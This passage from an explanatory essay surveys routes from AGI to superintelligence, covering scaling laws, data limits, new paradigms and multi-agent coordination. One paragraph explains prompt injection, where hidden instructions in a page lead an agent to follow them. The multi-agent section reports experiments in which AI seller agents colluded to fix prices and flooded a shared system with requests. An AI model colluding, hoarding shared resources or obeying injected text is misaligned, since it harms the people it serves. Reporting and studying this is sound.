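| 6 × 10²⁶ | 1.773 | 0.035 | 17.0% |
| 6 × 10²⁷ | 1.749 | 0.025 | 17.4% |
| Unlimited | 1.690 | | 18.5% |

Each step costs ten times as much as the one before and brings about 30% less improvement.

The exact constants are doubtful. In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI reconstructed the data from a chart in the original paper and found that the published constants fitted it poorly. Their own fit puts the floor at 1.82 and the gain from the first tenfold step at about 0.036. Their curve has the same shape, and the main practical lesson still holds. DeepMind's Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, used roughly the same compute as the earlier Gopher,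 with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, and outperformed it. Today's models differ from Chinchilla in their design and data, so the formula is more useful for showing how returns diminish than for predicting any current system's loss.

### Why lower loss doesn't translate simply into ability

The loss is an average over all tokens, and most tokens test very little. A comma counts as much as the decisive step in a proof. A model could therefore learn to reason much better while its loss hardly changed, or lower its loss by memorizing more names and dates.

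OpenAI accurately forecast the final loss of GPT-4 (2023) from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. It also forecast GPT-4's success rate on a set of programming problems from models trained with at most a thousandth. But some abilities did not improve steadily with scale. Earlier models had got worse as they grew on a test of judging whether a bet was wise given what the gambler knew at the time, regardless of the outcome. GPT-4 reversed that decline.

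In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues described many abilities that seemed absent in small models and seemed to appear suddenly in large ones. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the suddenness often came from how the tests were scored. If an answer is 20 tokens long and earns credit only when every token is right, a model that gets 90% of tokens right scores 12%. At 95% it scores 36%, and at 99% it scores 82%. The score can therefore rise sharply even when the underlying skill improves smoothly. Schaeffer and colleagues found that more than 92% of the apparent jumps in one large collection of tests occurred under just two scoring rules, neither of which gives partial credit.

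That makes the jumps less mysterious, but they still matter to users, who usually need the whole answer to be right. The same arithmetic is one reason diminishing returns in loss need not mean diminishing returns in usefulness. A model that makes a fatal error in 1% of steps has about an even chance of completing a 69-step task. If its error rate halves, it has the same chance of completing a 138-step task. Small improvements in an already accurate model can therefore greatly increase the length of the tasks it can do alone, at least if its errors are independent and it can't repair them.

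Genewein and colleagues leave open how ability grows with effective compute. If each equal gain in ability needs ten times as much effective compute, then even tenfold growth every year produces only linear progress. If ability grows in proportion to effective compute, the same growth produces exponential progress. They note that searching faster is not enough in most fields. Even in chess, where more computation does improve play, programs became strong by learning which moves to ignore. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* finds little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon, and describes the opposing view as a hunch that such a crude strategy couldn't create superintelligence. A hunch is weak evidence, but a smooth loss curve doesn't refute it, because superintelligence is defined by abilities rather than loss.

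### Stitching benchmarks into one scale

To measure how ability grows over several years, researchers need a test that lasts that long, and few do. Once models score near 100%, a benchmark can no longer tell them apart, while a new and harder one has no results for old models. The 2025 analysis by Anson Ho and colleagues that put algorithmic progress at about 6x a year dealt with this by joining many benchmarks together. Their method gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope s. The expected score is

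score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

so a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope sets how quickly scores rise as capability passes that point. A computer then finds the values that best fit all the known scores at once.

Models tested on both an old and a new benchmark make it possible to place the two benchmarks on a shared scale. Suppose an easy benchmark has difficulty 0 and a hard one has difficulty 4, both with a slope of 1. A model that scores 88% on the easy benchmark and 12% on the hard one is at 2 on this scale. An older model tested only on the easy benchmark, with a score of 50%, is at 0. A newer model tested only on the hard benchmark, also with a score of 50%, is at 4. Its expected score on the easy benchmark is 98%, though nobody has run that test.

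Epoch AI uses this method for its Capabilities Index, and sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. In December 2025 Epoch AI found that the best score had risen by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and about 15 points a year after that. The acceleration roughly coincided with the arrival of models trained to reason at length, so it is better evidence of gains from reinforcement learning and test-time compute than of gains from larger pretraining runs.

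The index has no natural unit. Going from 130 to 140 may be a larger or smaller change in what a model can do than going from 140 to 150, so steady growth on the index could accompany accelerating or slowing growth in economic value. A single number also doesn't show how a model's abilities vary across tasks, and it can be distorted if models have memorized benchmark answers. The index is most useful for spotting a change in the pace of progress. A forecast that extends the line to ASI would have to assume that results on tests not yet written will follow the same pattern as results on past ones.

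### More computation at test time

Test-time compute is the computation a model spends on reasoning or searching before it answers. When OpenAI introduced its reasoning model o1 in September 2024, it showed that accuracy on competition mathematics rose by roughly the same amount with each doubling of test-time compute. On the 2024 AIME exam, o1 averaged 74% with one attempt per problem. Taking the most common of 64 answers raised this to 83%, and having a trained scorer choose among 1,000 answers raised it to 93%. OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o, which did not reason at length, averaged 12%.

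The returns diminish here too, and they depend on recognizing a good answer. In 2024 Bradley Brown and colleagues gave an open model repeated attempts at repairing real software faults. The model repaired 15.9% of the faults when it had one attempt at each. When it had 250, at least one attempt succeeded for 56% of them, and the software's own tests could identify the successes. On mathematics problems without an automatic check, the usual ways of choosing among the answers stopped improving after several hundred attempts.

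Test-time compute can partly replace model size. Charlie Snell and colleagues found in 2024 that, with the same total compute, a small model given extra thinking time could beat one 14 times larger on problems the small model already solved some of the time. On the hardest problems, a larger model was the better use of compute. Long reasoning also takes a lot of compute on a very large model, because each token requires more. Genewein and colleagues therefore expect model sizes to grow more slowly than effective compute.

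### The data wall

The scaling law requires more text as well as more parameters, but the supply of human text grows far more slowly than training runs do. In a 2024 analysis that Genewein and colleagues cite, Pablo Villalobos and colleagues estimated the stock of usable public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. This estimate already allows for training on good text several times. They expected developers to be using all of it between 2026 and 2032. Genewein and colleagues expect high-quality text to run out later this decade.

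A rough calculation gives a similar date. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models, released in April 2025, on about 36 trillion tokens, some of them already synthetic. If training compute grows fourfold a year and developers divide it evenly between parameters and data, the amount of data doubles every year. It would then reach 300 trillion tokens around 2028. A stock of 1,000 trillion tokens would last less than two years longer.

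Developers may also use up text faster than the scaling law recommends. Chinchilla had 20 training tokens per parameter. Meta trained the smallest of its first Llama 3 models, with 8 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens, or almost 1,900 per parameter. This wastes training compute, but it produces a small, capable model that takes little compute to run and can therefore reason for longer.

Models could still improve for a while after the text ran out. In the example above, making the model ten times larger with the data fixed at 10 trillion tokens lowers the loss by 0.040, compared with 0.050 for scaling model and data together with the same compute. The next tenfold increase lowers it by only 0.018, compared with 0.035. Even an infinitely large model could not get the loss below 1.784, which balanced scaling would reach with about 45 times the original compute. Images, audio and especially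 video could extend the supply, but Genewein and colleagues doubt that people produce any of them quickly enough to keep up.

### Training models on generated data

AI can write unlimited text, so its own output is the obvious replacement. In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues tested the simplest version of this by training each generation of a small language model on text written by the previous one. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with differently coloured tails.

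Rare features of the data disappear first. If an expression occurs in one sentence out of 1,000, a sample of 1,000 sentences has a 37% chance of missing it. A model won't learn the expression from a sample that lacks it, so later generations trained on that model's output don't recover it. Errors also accumulate, because each model learns the previous model's mistakes as if they were facts about the world.

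However, developers rarely throw away their human text. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues showed in 2024 that the collapse depended on replacing the old data in every generation. In their simplified mathematical model, replacement makes the error grow in proportion to the number of generations, so after ten generations it is ten times the original. If each generation instead adds its output to everything collected before, the error never exceeds 1.65 times the original. They found the same pattern in experiments with language models. Accumulation prevents collapse, but it doesn't by itself produce a better model.

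For a model to improve by training on generated data, that data has to be better than what the model usually writes. One way to get such data is to let a model attempt a problem many times and keep only the successful attempts. Avi Singh and colleagues did this in 2023 with mathematics and programming problems, and the resulting models outperformed ones trained on human solutions. On the programming problems, though, most of the gain came from the first round of generating and training. Genewein and colleagues compare such loops to AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go from its own games.

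DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, took the idea much further. Reinforcement learning alone, with rewards for correct answers and no human examples of reasoning, raised a model's score on the AIME exam from 15.6% to 71%. DeepSeek then used R1, which needs a lot of compute at test time, to produce about 800,000 training examples for smaller models. One with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6%, whereas direct reinforcement learning on the same small model reached only 47%. Like other cases of distillation, the second experiment is better evidence that one model's skill can be passed to another than that skill can keep rising indefinitely.

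These methods make up for a shortage of text by using more compute. A model uses roughly two operations per parameter to write a token and six to learn from one. If one attempt in ten succeeds, the model uses 20 operations per parameter to write each token worth keeping, plus six to learn from it. The total of 26 is a little over four times the six needed to learn from existing text, an increase equal to about one year's growth in the compute used for the largest training runs. That is manageable where attempts succeed fairly often and a program can recognize success. Problems at the edge of a model's ability, where perhaps one attempt in 10,000 works, require much more compute.

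DeepMind's Adaptive Agent trained on a vast number of automatically generated virtual tasks, and a faster computer can generate more of them. But simulation has a similar requirement, because an agent that trains in a poor simulation of a business or a laboratory learns the simulation's mistakes. In mathematics and programming, then, the data wall probably only adds to the cost of training, as Genewein and colleagues suggest it could more generally. For legal judgement, political strategy or the management of a company, nobody has a comparably easy way to check answers, and human text may remain the main source of data for longer.

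### Would billions of copies amount to superintelligence?

Even if models stopped getting smarter at AGI, developers could run more of them. Genewein and colleagues find it hard to deny that millions or billions of human-level systems, each running orders of magnitude faster than today, would be the step from AGI to ASI. They think the main question on this path may be whether scaling can continue for long enough.

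Developers would have enough computing capacity to run many copies of an AGI. Chips that train the 100-billion-parameter model in 100 days perform about 7 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. Ignoring memory limits, they could then run about 43,000 copies of it, each writing 80 tokens a second. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, the same developer could run a billion copies in under four and a half years. An AGI may need a much larger model, but each tenfold increase in the compute needed to run it would delay this by only a year. Even at human speed, a billion copies would do 200,000 years of work in less than two hours, as much as the group of experts in the ASI definition.

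But hours of work are a poor measure of what a group can achieve. More copies help most when a job divides into separate parts or when only one attempt has to succeed. If each attempt at a problem has a one-in-a-million chance of success, a billion attempts should produce about 1,000 solutions. A proof checker could identify them, but without one they would be hard to find among nearly a billion failures. If the problem needs an idea that none of the copies can have, every attempt will fail.

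Faster copies help with work in which each step depends on the one before. A project of 1,000 such steps that each take a day lasts 1,000 days however many copies work on it, but a copy that works 100 times as fast finishes in ten. If 100 of those days are laboratory experiments that can't be sped up, the project takes 109 days. Speeding up a copy is also harder than adding more copies. Extra chips can easily run extra copies, but they speed up a single copy only if they split the model among themselves and exchange data quickly.

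Smarter copies can solve problems that the others can't solve at all, and making smarter copies requires better training or larger models. A chess game from 1999 gives some idea of how far greater numbers can make up for lower ability. Garry Kasparov, then world champion, played over the internet against more than 50,000 people, who discussed each move, got advice from several strong young players, and chose the move by vote. Kasparov won after 62 moves and later said he had put more effort into this game than into any other. With that advice, the crowd came much closer to beating him than its average member could have.

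The argument for ASI through copies is therefore strong for work that is easy to divide and check, and for long digital projects that speed would shorten. It is weaker for the requirement that an ASI outperform experts at *virtually all* tasks, because an AGI only has to match the median person at *most* of them. If an AGI can't learn from months of experience, for example, a billion copies with the same parameters can't either, unless they find a way to share what each has learned. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, the futurist Ramez Naam (2026) doubts that many agents working in parallel will bring dramatic gains in ability. How much they can gain depends on how they divide the work and whether their mistakes differ, and adding chips doesn't determine either.

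## Second path: new kinds of AI system

Genewein's second path, which his essay calls "technological paradigm shifts", consists of changes in how developers design and train AI. Some would add to today's methods and others would replace them. This path is harder to forecast than scaling because there is no trend to extrapolate for inventions that nobody has made yet. Researchers can, however, examine where current methods fall short and how quickly those shortfalls are shrinking.

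### The current recipe

Nearly all leading language models are transformers. For each token, a transformer computes a list of numbers called a *query* and compares it with another list, called a *key*, for every earlier token. The better the match, the more information the model uses from that token. The model repeats this through many layers before it predicts the next token, and pretraining improves these predictions.

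In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, Vedder argues that architecture has mostly been secondary since GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, and that progress has come from training objectives, data and scale. Cleaning the data was a large part of this. Researchers cut one web crawl from 6.1 terabytes to 750 gigabytes by removing repeated passages, cookie notices and other junk.

After pretraining, developers train the model on examples of instructions and good responses. Reinforcement learning then trains it on its own attempts. Suppose the model tries a mathematics problem eight times and gets it right twice, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is 0.25. A simple version of the method weights each attempt by its reward minus this average, so each correct attempt gets +0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25. Training makes the tokens in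 the correct attempts more likely and those in the wrong ones less likely. If all eight attempts fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

The finished model then reasons at length before answering, looks up documents and uses tools such as a code interpreter. Genewein and colleagues report a fairly broad consensus that this recipe, as it stands, is not enough for human-level AGI.

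### Why prediction might go very far

There is a theoretical argument on the other side. The ideal predictor inside AIXI takes a weighted average over every computable source of data μ. It gives a sequence of observations x the probability

ξ(x) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × μ(x)

where K(μ) is again the length in bits of the shortest program for that source. The true source is one term in the sum, so ξ(x) is at least 2^(−K(μ)) × μ(x) for the true μ. Taking negative logarithms gives

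−log₂ ξ(x) ≤ −log₂ μ(x) + K(μ)

The left side is the predictor's total loss in bits, and the first term on the right is the loss of a predictor that knew the true source from the start. Not knowing the source therefore adds at most K(μ) bits to the total loss, however long the sequence. If the shortest program for the source is 1,000 bits long, the extra loss over a million observations averages at most 0.001 bits per observation.

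No computer can calculate that sum, but a network can learn to imitate averages of this kind. Suppose half of all coins always land heads and the other half are fair. After one head, Bayes' rule gives a 5/6 chance of another. A network trained on many sequences from such coins will also settle on 5/6, without being taught the rule, because five sixths of the sequences that start with a head continue with one. In 2024, Jordi Grau-Moya and colleagues at Google DeepMind extended this approach by training networks on the output of random programs, and the larger networks came closer to the ideal.

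Such results support the comparison between language models and AIXI's prediction step. They also show how a model with frozen parameters can update its beliefs as it processes text. Genewein and colleagues cite further work suggesting that the predictor could also take over most of what AIXI does. The argument assumes a large enough network, a training method that finds good parameters, and data from a wide enough range of sources. The last assumption is the most doubtful, since internet text covers what people have written about the world, a much narrower range than everything a program could produce.

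### Continual learning

Continual learning means picking up new skills from experience without losing old ones. Neural networks tend to fail at this because the same parameters serve many tasks, and training on a new task changes them with no regard for the old ones. In 2017 James Kirkpatrick and colleagues at DeepMind proposed adding a penalty to the loss on the new task:

total loss = new loss + (λ/2) × Σ Fᵢ × (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

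Here θᵢ is a parameter, θᵢ* is its value after the old task, and Fᵢ estimates how much the old task depends on it. The constant λ sets how strongly old skills are protected. The method penalizes changes to the parameters that matter most to the old task and lets the others change freely. This slows forgetting, but each protected parameter reduces the network's capacity to learn new tasks.

Networks can also lose the ability to learn. Shibhansh Dohare, Richard Sutton and colleagues found in 2023 that a network's accuracy fell from 89% on an early image task to 77% on the 2,000th. Their remedy, continual backpropagation, keeps resetting a few rarely useful units. In Sequoia Capital's podcast *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton calls forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind this algorithm. His claim goes beyond the experiment, which mainly tested learning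 new things rather than remembering old ones.

In 2026, GPT-6 Astra achieved a near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar environments, once the software preserved its reasoning between requests. So for tasks short enough to fit in a model's working memory, better notes can make up for frozen parameters almost completely. For jobs that take months to learn, the gap left by frozen parameters is closing more slowly, if at all.

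### World models and decisions

A world model predicts how an environment will respond to an action, so an agent can test plans before carrying them out. ARC-AGI-3 tests this fairly directly, because the agent has to work out the rules and the goal by acting. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the benchmark in March 2026, people could solve all the environments and the leading models scored under 1%. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 70.3% with the standard software. That is very fast progress, but the environments are small digital worlds that respond instantly and always follow their rules, unlike a company or a living cell.

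Good decisions also require an agent to know what its own actions reveal. In 2021, Pedro Ortega and colleagues at DeepMind showed how a model that learns from other people's records can get this wrong. If an expert knows which of two doors hides a prize and always opens the right one, a model trained to imitate recordings of the expert learns that the prize is behind the opened door. When the model acts on its own, it picks a door at random, treats its choice as evidence, and becomes certain that the prize is there, although the chance is only 50%. Genewein and colleagues call this self-delusion. Reinforcement learning helps because the model sees what happens after its own choices, including the wrong ones.

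The two studies cited for weak decision-making are from 2025, which is old for this subject. One, by Anian Ruoss and colleagues, gave models up to hundreds of expert demonstrations of simple games and tasks, but the models often improved little. But in 2026, agents translated an entire large program into another programming language. Their decision-making is clearly improving for this sort of work, where software tests catch a bad decision soon after the agent makes it. The translation is weaker evidence of progress on decisions whose effects appear a year later.

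### Data efficiency

Children hear perhaps 100 million words by the age of 13. Qwen3 was trained on 36 trillion tokens, roughly 300,000 times as much. This comparison somewhat overstates how efficiently people learn, since children also see, touch and experiment, and evolution has prepared their brains for learning. Even so, the shortage of text would matter much less if a system could learn as much as Qwen3 did from a few billion tokens.

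Some of the waste is avoidable. In 2025 Konwoo Kim and colleagues at Stanford studied how to train a language model with plenty of compute but little text. They made repeated passes over the data, penalized large parameters far more heavily than usual, and averaged the predictions of several models. They estimated that these steps could match the standard recipe with about a fifth of the data. This helps with the data wall, but a factor of five is small next to 300,000, and the experiments used only 200 million tokens.

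After pretraining, models seem to learn much more efficiently. ARC-AGI-3 scores agents partly on how many actions they need compared with people, so GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score means it learned the benchmark's new environments from about as little experience as a person would need. The inefficiency is largely in acquiring general knowledge the first time, where the gap between models and people was still enormous in 2026.

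### Extending the recipe or replacing it

Genewein and colleagues distinguish evolutions of the current approach from paradigm shifts. Evolutions are topics that many researchers already pursue with frontier-scale models, such as continual learning, longer memory and training in interactive environments. Genewein and colleagues think some of these will be necessary for AGI. Paradigm shifts are more drastic changes, such as a completely new architecture or a new way of adjusting parameters, and will probably come only when the evolutions stop working.

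Longer memory is an example of an evolution. In a standard transformer, text ten times as long needs about 100 times as many comparisons between tokens. Mamba, an alternative design from 2023, keeps a running summary of fixed size, so the work grows only tenfold, but the summary can lose details that matter later. Retrieval avoids this by storing documents outside the model and looking up the relevant ones, but it works only if the search finds them.

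Possible replacements include chips that imitate the brief electrical pulses of neurons, analog computing, and pretraining by reinforcement learning instead of by predicting text. The line between evolving today's systems and replacing them is blurry. For example, world models appear in the report both as a way to evolve today's systems and, in explicit form, as a possible paradigm shift. A useful test is whether developers could still start by training on a huge collection of existing data, as they do with most of today's methods.

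Some faults may not be curable within that approach. *Prompt injection* is an attack in which someone hides instructions in a web page or document and an agent that reads it follows them. According to the theory of prediction, a good predictor of varied text has to notice when the text changes course and adapt. Injected instructions exploit that ability, which may explain why the attack is hard to stop. The problem has eased with newer models, as have the others that Genewein and colleagues list, including made-up facts, but they leave open whether this will continue.

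A replacement for the transformer might also be hard to recognize at first. Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM was much smaller in small training runs than in large ones, so a laboratory that tests new designs only on small models could easily discard one that would beat the transformer at larger scale.

### Silver and Sutton's case for experience

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argued in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that human data could not take AI much further. They wanted agents that act in the world over one long stream of experience and learn from measurable results instead of a person's opinion of an answer. A health agent, for example, could follow someone's sleep and heart rate for months and learn which advice worked.

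Their best evidence was AlphaProof, a DeepMind system for proving theorems. It started with around 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated about 100 million more by working with a proof checker. AlphaZero had needed no human games. In both cases, however, results could be checked perfectly and almost instantly. AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess against itself in nine hours. If each game had been a laboratory experiment that took a day, one laboratory would have needed 120,000 years, and 10,000 laboratories would have needed twelve. Learning from experience in the physical world therefore requires either a good simulator or a system that learns far more from each trial than AlphaZero did.

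Sutton rejects the use of a simulator. In the Sequoia podcast, he and Khurram Javed, his co-founder at the new company Oak Lab, call synthetic data "a big mistake". They argue that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent's approximations need constant updating. Sutton estimates that language models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence.

Silver has founded Ineffable Intelligence in London to build a "superlearner" that discovers knowledge from its own experience, from motor skills to scientific breakthroughs, without relying on human data. According to The Next Web's *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*, the company raised $1.1 billion in its first round and later reached a reported valuation of $5.1 billion, with no product or revenue. In June 2026 it chose Google Cloud to supply a very large cluster of Nvidia's Vera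 Rubin chips. The funding shows that investors take Silver's record seriously, but it is not evidence that the method works outside games and mathematics. One of those investors is Sequoia, whose podcast featured Sutton.

### The abstraction barrier

The last weakness, difficulty forming new concepts, may be the most serious. The abstraction barrier is the hypothesis that systems trained mainly on human writing cannot get beyond human concepts, and are superhuman only in speed and memory. Genewein and colleagues credit the hypothesis to their co-author Alexander Lerchner. They illustrate it by imagining a modern model trained on as many tokens as usual, but with only the scientific knowledge of the time before Newton. They think it "highly improbable" that this model could reason its way to general relativity, let alone quantum mechanics, without concepts such as calculus, universal gravitation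 and electromagnetism.

The philosophical argument behind this comes from Lerchner's *The Abstraction Fallacy* (2026). A transistor at 2.0 volts is physically different from one at 2.1 volts, but an engineer may count both voltages as the symbol 1. Lerchner argues that physics alone does not determine which states count as the same symbol, so an experiencing agent, a "mapmaker", has to decide. He also thinks concepts come from experience, so a program that groups similar data points without experiencing red produces a dense region in a table of numbers, not the concept of redness.

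This is an argument about consciousness. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026), which defends it, says explicitly that Lerchner's main target is the idea that language models or a future AGI could be conscious. To establish a limit on discovery, the argument would also have to show that only a concept in Lerchner's sense can serve as a concept in science, and he gives little reason to believe that. He notes that a computer simulating photosynthesis makes no glucose, but if a computer simulating a physicist writes down a correct equation, the equation is still correct. The theory of universal prediction also counts against a general limit on computation, since its hypotheses include every program, whether or not anyone has a word for what the program describes.

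A narrower version of the argument, about training, is more convincing. The best possible predictor of pre-Newtonian text predicts what pre-Newtonian authors would write, including their mistakes. If a model worked out relativity, its loss on that text would hardly improve. Silver and Sutton similarly argued that a model trained to imitate the thinking of 300 years ago might have reasoned in terms of Newtonian mechanics. To go further, they wrote, it would have had to make predictions, run experiments and revise its principles.

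Yet the thought experiment sets a standard that no person has met. A scholar with only seventeenth-century books would not have arrived at general relativity either. The theory came 228 years after Newton's *Principia*, and those years brought new instruments, new mathematics and many experiments.

### Models without modern knowledge

Models trained only on old text now exist, but they are weak tests. Ranke-4B, from researchers in Zurich, has 4 billion parameters and was trained on 80 billion tokens of historical text. One version's training text stops at 1913, two years before general relativity. Ranke-4B was trained on about 1/450 as much text as Qwen3, so its small scale would be enough to explain a failure to find Einstein's theory.

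Talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model from 2026, learned from text published before 1931. After its developers showed it a few programs in Python, a language that dates from 1991, it could write some very simple programs, mostly small changes to the examples. It did much worse than a model trained on modern text, but it used a notation that its training data could not have contained. This is a small step beyond the concepts it inherited, though people supplied the examples.

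*AI-Newton* (2025) takes the opposite approach, with a system that starts from positions and times and no physics. One of the concepts it builds is mass. Suppose one ball stretches a hanging spring by 2 centimetres and another stretches it by 6. The program can give the second ball a number three times as large. If each ball then bounces on the spring, the heavier one oscillates at about 58% (1/√3) of the lighter one's frequency, so the same number fits both experiments. The program derives mass from the first experiment in some runs and from the second in others, and it also builds more complex concepts such as energy.

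This contradicts the claim that computation cannot find a physical concept from raw measurements. However, the developers knew what they hoped to find, and they chose the experiments and the mathematical language the program could use to express concepts. A scientist with a new problem has to make those choices too.

One could also object that mass was never new to the program, since it only combined things it already had. The philosopher Jerry Fodor similarly argued that people never learn fundamentally new concepts. In *The End of Radical Concept Nativism*, Rule and Piantadosi (2025) reply that his argument departs from how human minds work, and that people do, in an important sense, learn new concepts. If combining old elements counts as novelty in a person, it seems that it should count in a machine too.

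### Does new mathematics settle it?

In 2026, AI systems produced mathematical proofs that no one had found before, which makes it hard to maintain that AI only repeats what people know. Besides the Riemann hypothesis, they proved that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can become infinite in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. They also produced a computer-checked proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which limits how much quantum computers can speed up certain calculations.

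ARC-AGI-3 is weaker evidence of novelty, because its designers built the environments so that ordinary people could solve them. This means people already had the necessary concepts. A high score shows that a model can quickly work out which familiar ideas apply.

Genewein and colleagues reply using the philosopher Margaret Boden's three levels of creativity: combining familiar ideas, exploring an existing space of ideas, and creating a new space, as relativity and quantum theory did. AlphaGo's Move 37 surprised expert commentators, but it was a discovery inside a game that people had invented. AI's proofs arguably also belong to the first two levels, since people had posed the questions in their own terms.

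*LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (2026) uses Max Planck to show the difference. Classical physics gave every frequency of radiation in a hot cavity the same average energy, kT, where T is temperature and k is a constant. With no upper limit on frequency, the total was infinite. Planck proposed in 1900 that energy comes in packets of size hν, proportional to the frequency ν, which makes the average

hν / (e^(hν/kT) − 1)

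When a packet's energy is ten times kT, this is about 1/2,200 of the classical value, so high frequencies contribute almost nothing and the total is finite. No one could have deduced this rule from classical physics, because classical physics contradicts it. The paper calls this step *abduction*, the inference of a new case or rule that would explain a surprising result. A theorem prover works within its axioms, so it never has to do this.

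But old questions in mathematics often lead to new ideas. Évariste Galois developed the idea of a group to determine which polynomial equations can be solved in terms of roots. A proof checker would accept his definition as a combination of existing ones, but its output would not show that the definition would reshape algebra. So an AI's proof may contain a new concept even if it uses only existing mathematics, and checking that the proof is correct does not settle whether it does. Mathematicians will have to see whether any definition from these proofs becomes useful elsewhere, which could take years.

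Ordinary research by AI looks less adventurous so far. In *Advice for young researchers*, Togelius (2026) writes that agents in his field, AI for games and creativity, can now turn a prompt into a finished paper. These papers are typically "fairly solid but also quite boring" and make incremental progress on a minor problem. He adds that a paper like this used to be a respectable first one for a doctoral student. Few of those students went on to found a new branch of science, so typical output is a poor guide to the limits of AI, as it is to the limits of people.

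*Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026) cites the economist W. Brian Arthur's view that technological innovation is largely the recombination of existing components, principles and practices. If he is right, a system that the barrier limited to recombining existing ideas might still outdo large groups of experts at most engineering, medicine and software, and fall short mainly where a field needs a fundamentally new concept, such as Planck's quantum. For those cases, Genewein and colleagues suggest systems that form concepts from raw sensor data and test them in the physical world. Their progress would depend much more on the speed of experiments than on computing power.

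## Third path: many agents working together

Genewein and colleagues think that a group of AI systems might reach ASI even if the abstraction barrier kept each of them near human level. People already achieve things together that none of them could alone. Companies design and build airliners, markets keep cities supplied with food although no trader understands the whole supply chain, and research communities solve problems that their best members could not solve alone. On this path, which Genewein calls "improving agent coordination", thousands or millions of AGI-level agents would organize themselves in similar ways.

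More copies of an AGI can do more work, but coordination could also change what the group is able to do, because its results depend on how members divide the work and settle disagreements. Genewein and colleagues draw on the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit, who argue that an organization can have beliefs and goals of its own. Suppose three agents run a company that sells a drug only if it is both safe and effective. A thinks it is both, B thinks it is safe but ineffective, and C thinks it is effective but unsafe. If the company votes on safety and effectiveness separately, each passes two to one, so it sells the drug. But if the same three agents vote directly on the sale, B and C reject it.

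### Central direction and agent markets

A human manager can closely supervise perhaps ten people, so a company of a million needs about six levels of management, and information gets lost at each one. Genewein and colleagues suggest that an AGI chief executive could almost literally talk to every employee, so the company would need far fewer levels. The employees might be copies of a single agent, all with the same goals.

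Reading that much would be feasible. If a million agents each send a daily report of 500 tokens, a model with 100 billion parameters needs about 10²⁰ operations to read them all. A chip that performs 5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second could do this in under six hours. But 500 million tokens is probably far more than the model can keep in working memory. Several copies would each have to read and summarize some of the reports, which would bring back some of the hierarchy.

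The alternative is an economy of agents with their own budgets and goals. The Cosmos Institute's *Faster Horses* describes agents that negotiate prices, place orders with one another and rate each other's trustworthiness. Auctions could divide scarce resources among them. Suppose three agents want the same hour on a computer cluster, and it is worth $50, $30 and $20 to them. Each submits a secret bid, and the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Bidding below the hour's value risks losing a good deal and bidding above it risks overpaying, so each agent does best to bid what the hour is worth to it. The first agent wins and pays $30, and the auctioneer doesn't need to know what the work is.

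Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that planners cannot match markets because useful knowledge is scattered among millions of people who cannot easily pass it on. This argument is weaker for AI agents that can send one another almost everything they know. Genewein and colleagues expect different forms of organization to suit different situations.

Experiments in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) suggest why agents might need prices, and how prices could fail. When agents shared a system of limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate, they flooded it with requests. In one run they submitted 2.4 million jobs and the system accepted 117. A small charge per request would have made that strategy expensive. In a pricing game, three to eight agents acted as sellers, each trying to maximize its own profit. When they had a private channel, they agreed on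 minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they still matched prices to the penny by watching the public listings. If the bidders in the auction colluded like this, the winner might pay almost nothing, and the price would no longer reflect how much anyone else wanted the hour.

### The limit on speed

A formula that the computer designer Gene Amdahl inspired in 1967 gives the most that extra agents can speed up a fixed task. If a share *s* of the work has to happen in sequence, and *n* agents can divide the rest perfectly, then

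speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/n)

For example, a project takes one agent 100 hours, and five of those hours consist of steps that each depend on the one before.

| Agents | Time needed | Speed-up | Share of the agents' time in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 hours | 1x | 100% |
| 10 | 14.5 hours | 6.9x | 69% |
| 100 | 5.95 hours | 16.8x | 17% |
| 1,000 | 5.1 hours | 19.6x | 2% |
| 1,000,000 | 5 hours | just under 20x | 0.002% |

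The project can never take less than five hours, so no number of agents makes it more than 20 times faster. Coordination reduces the possible speedup further. If every agent adds 36 seconds of discussion that the whole group has to wait for, 100 agents need about seven hours and 1,000 agents need about 15, which is longer than a group of ten would need.

The formula assumes that the project stays the same size. In 1988 John Gustafson pointed out that people with more processors usually take on bigger problems. If the part that agents can divide grows to 95,000 hours while the sequential part stays at five, 1,000 agents finish in 100 hours, about 950 times as fast as one agent. A million agents might therefore achieve much more in a field with thousands of separate questions than on one long proof.

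### Experiments on adding agents

Experiments with language models also show that the benefit depends on the task. In June 2025 Anthropic reported that a lead agent with a few helpers did 90% better than a single agent on an internal test of research questions. But groups of agents typically used nearly four times as many tokens as single agents, and token use alone explained 80% of the variation in scores on a related web-search benchmark. Much of the gain may therefore have come from using more tokens.

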